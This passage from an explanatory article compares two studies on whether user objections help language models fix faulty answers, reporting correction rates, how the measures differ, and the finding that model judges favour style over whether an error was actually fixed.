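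Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend reach the opposite conclusion in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (September 2026). They took 500 good answers, made four faulty versions of each, for instance by reversing a condition in code, and had a model write the objection a user might make. They also used 1,000 objections from real chats. Two models of different sizes then tried to improve the answers, with and without the objection.

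The objection raised the correction rate in every comparison. On planted errors, the larger model fixed 95.6% with the objection and 86.3% without it. On the real chats, the larger model's rate rose from 70% to 89% and the smaller model's from 26% to 53%. A bare statement that the answer was wrong also helped, by about 3 percentage points for the larger model, compared with 9 for an objection that explained the correction. A lay user who can only say that something seems wrong is therefore still useful, though less so than an expert, and only if they notice the error.

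Yet when a strong model judged the versions written with and without the user's objection, and did not see the objection itself, it often preferred the one written without it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues examined real chats where only the version written with the feedback had fixed the problem. The judge chose that version in 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. The researchers found signs that the judge favored improvements in style and overlooked whether the error was gone.

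| | Liu and colleagues | Don-Yehiya and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Objections used | All kinds, from chats with 2023 models | Written for planted errors, or real ones that should apply to every user |
| What the models did | Rewrote answers, then trained on them | Rewrote answers only |
| Main measure | A model's preference between answers, and scores on new questions | Whether the new answer fixed the problem |

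Much of the disagreement comes from the measures. Both studies found that a model judge tends to prefer answers written without the feedback. Liu and colleagues took this as a sign that the feedback was weak, while Don-Yehiya and colleagues separately checked whether the error was gone and could attribute the preference to the judge. That check is convincing for planted errors, because the researchers knew what the error was and people largely agreed with the automatic verdicts. It is much less convincing for real chats, where agreement between people and the automatic check was only 0.24 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and the check tested whether the answer had followed the objection, not whether the objection was right.

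It also matters which objections a model is trained on. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The vegan recipe is a better answer for that person, but a model trained on it might start giving vegan recipes to everyone. They therefore discarded such objections, which made up more than half of the real ones. Liu and colleagues kept them, and suspect that training a model to guess unstated wishes makes it worse at following clear instructions. That would explain why their models got worse on longer questions, which tend to spell out what the user wants.

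GPT-4 scored the trained models, so the same bias toward style may have contributed to the decline, but bad judging alone can't easily explain a fall from 56 to 32. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to training but did not test this. So far, there is good evidence that an accurate objection helps a model repair its current answer, and mixed evidence on whether training on many objections produces a better model.

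Their work also raises a problem for developers who want to use model judges where users lack expertise. They had the larger model compare answers from the smaller one, only one of which had fixed the planted error. The larger model chose correctly 87.7% of the time for errors it could fix without help, and 72.2% of the time for errors it could fix only when told about them. A judge built on the same model as the assistant will therefore tend to be weakest on the mistakes the assistant can't correct by itself, where an expert's objection would have been most useful.
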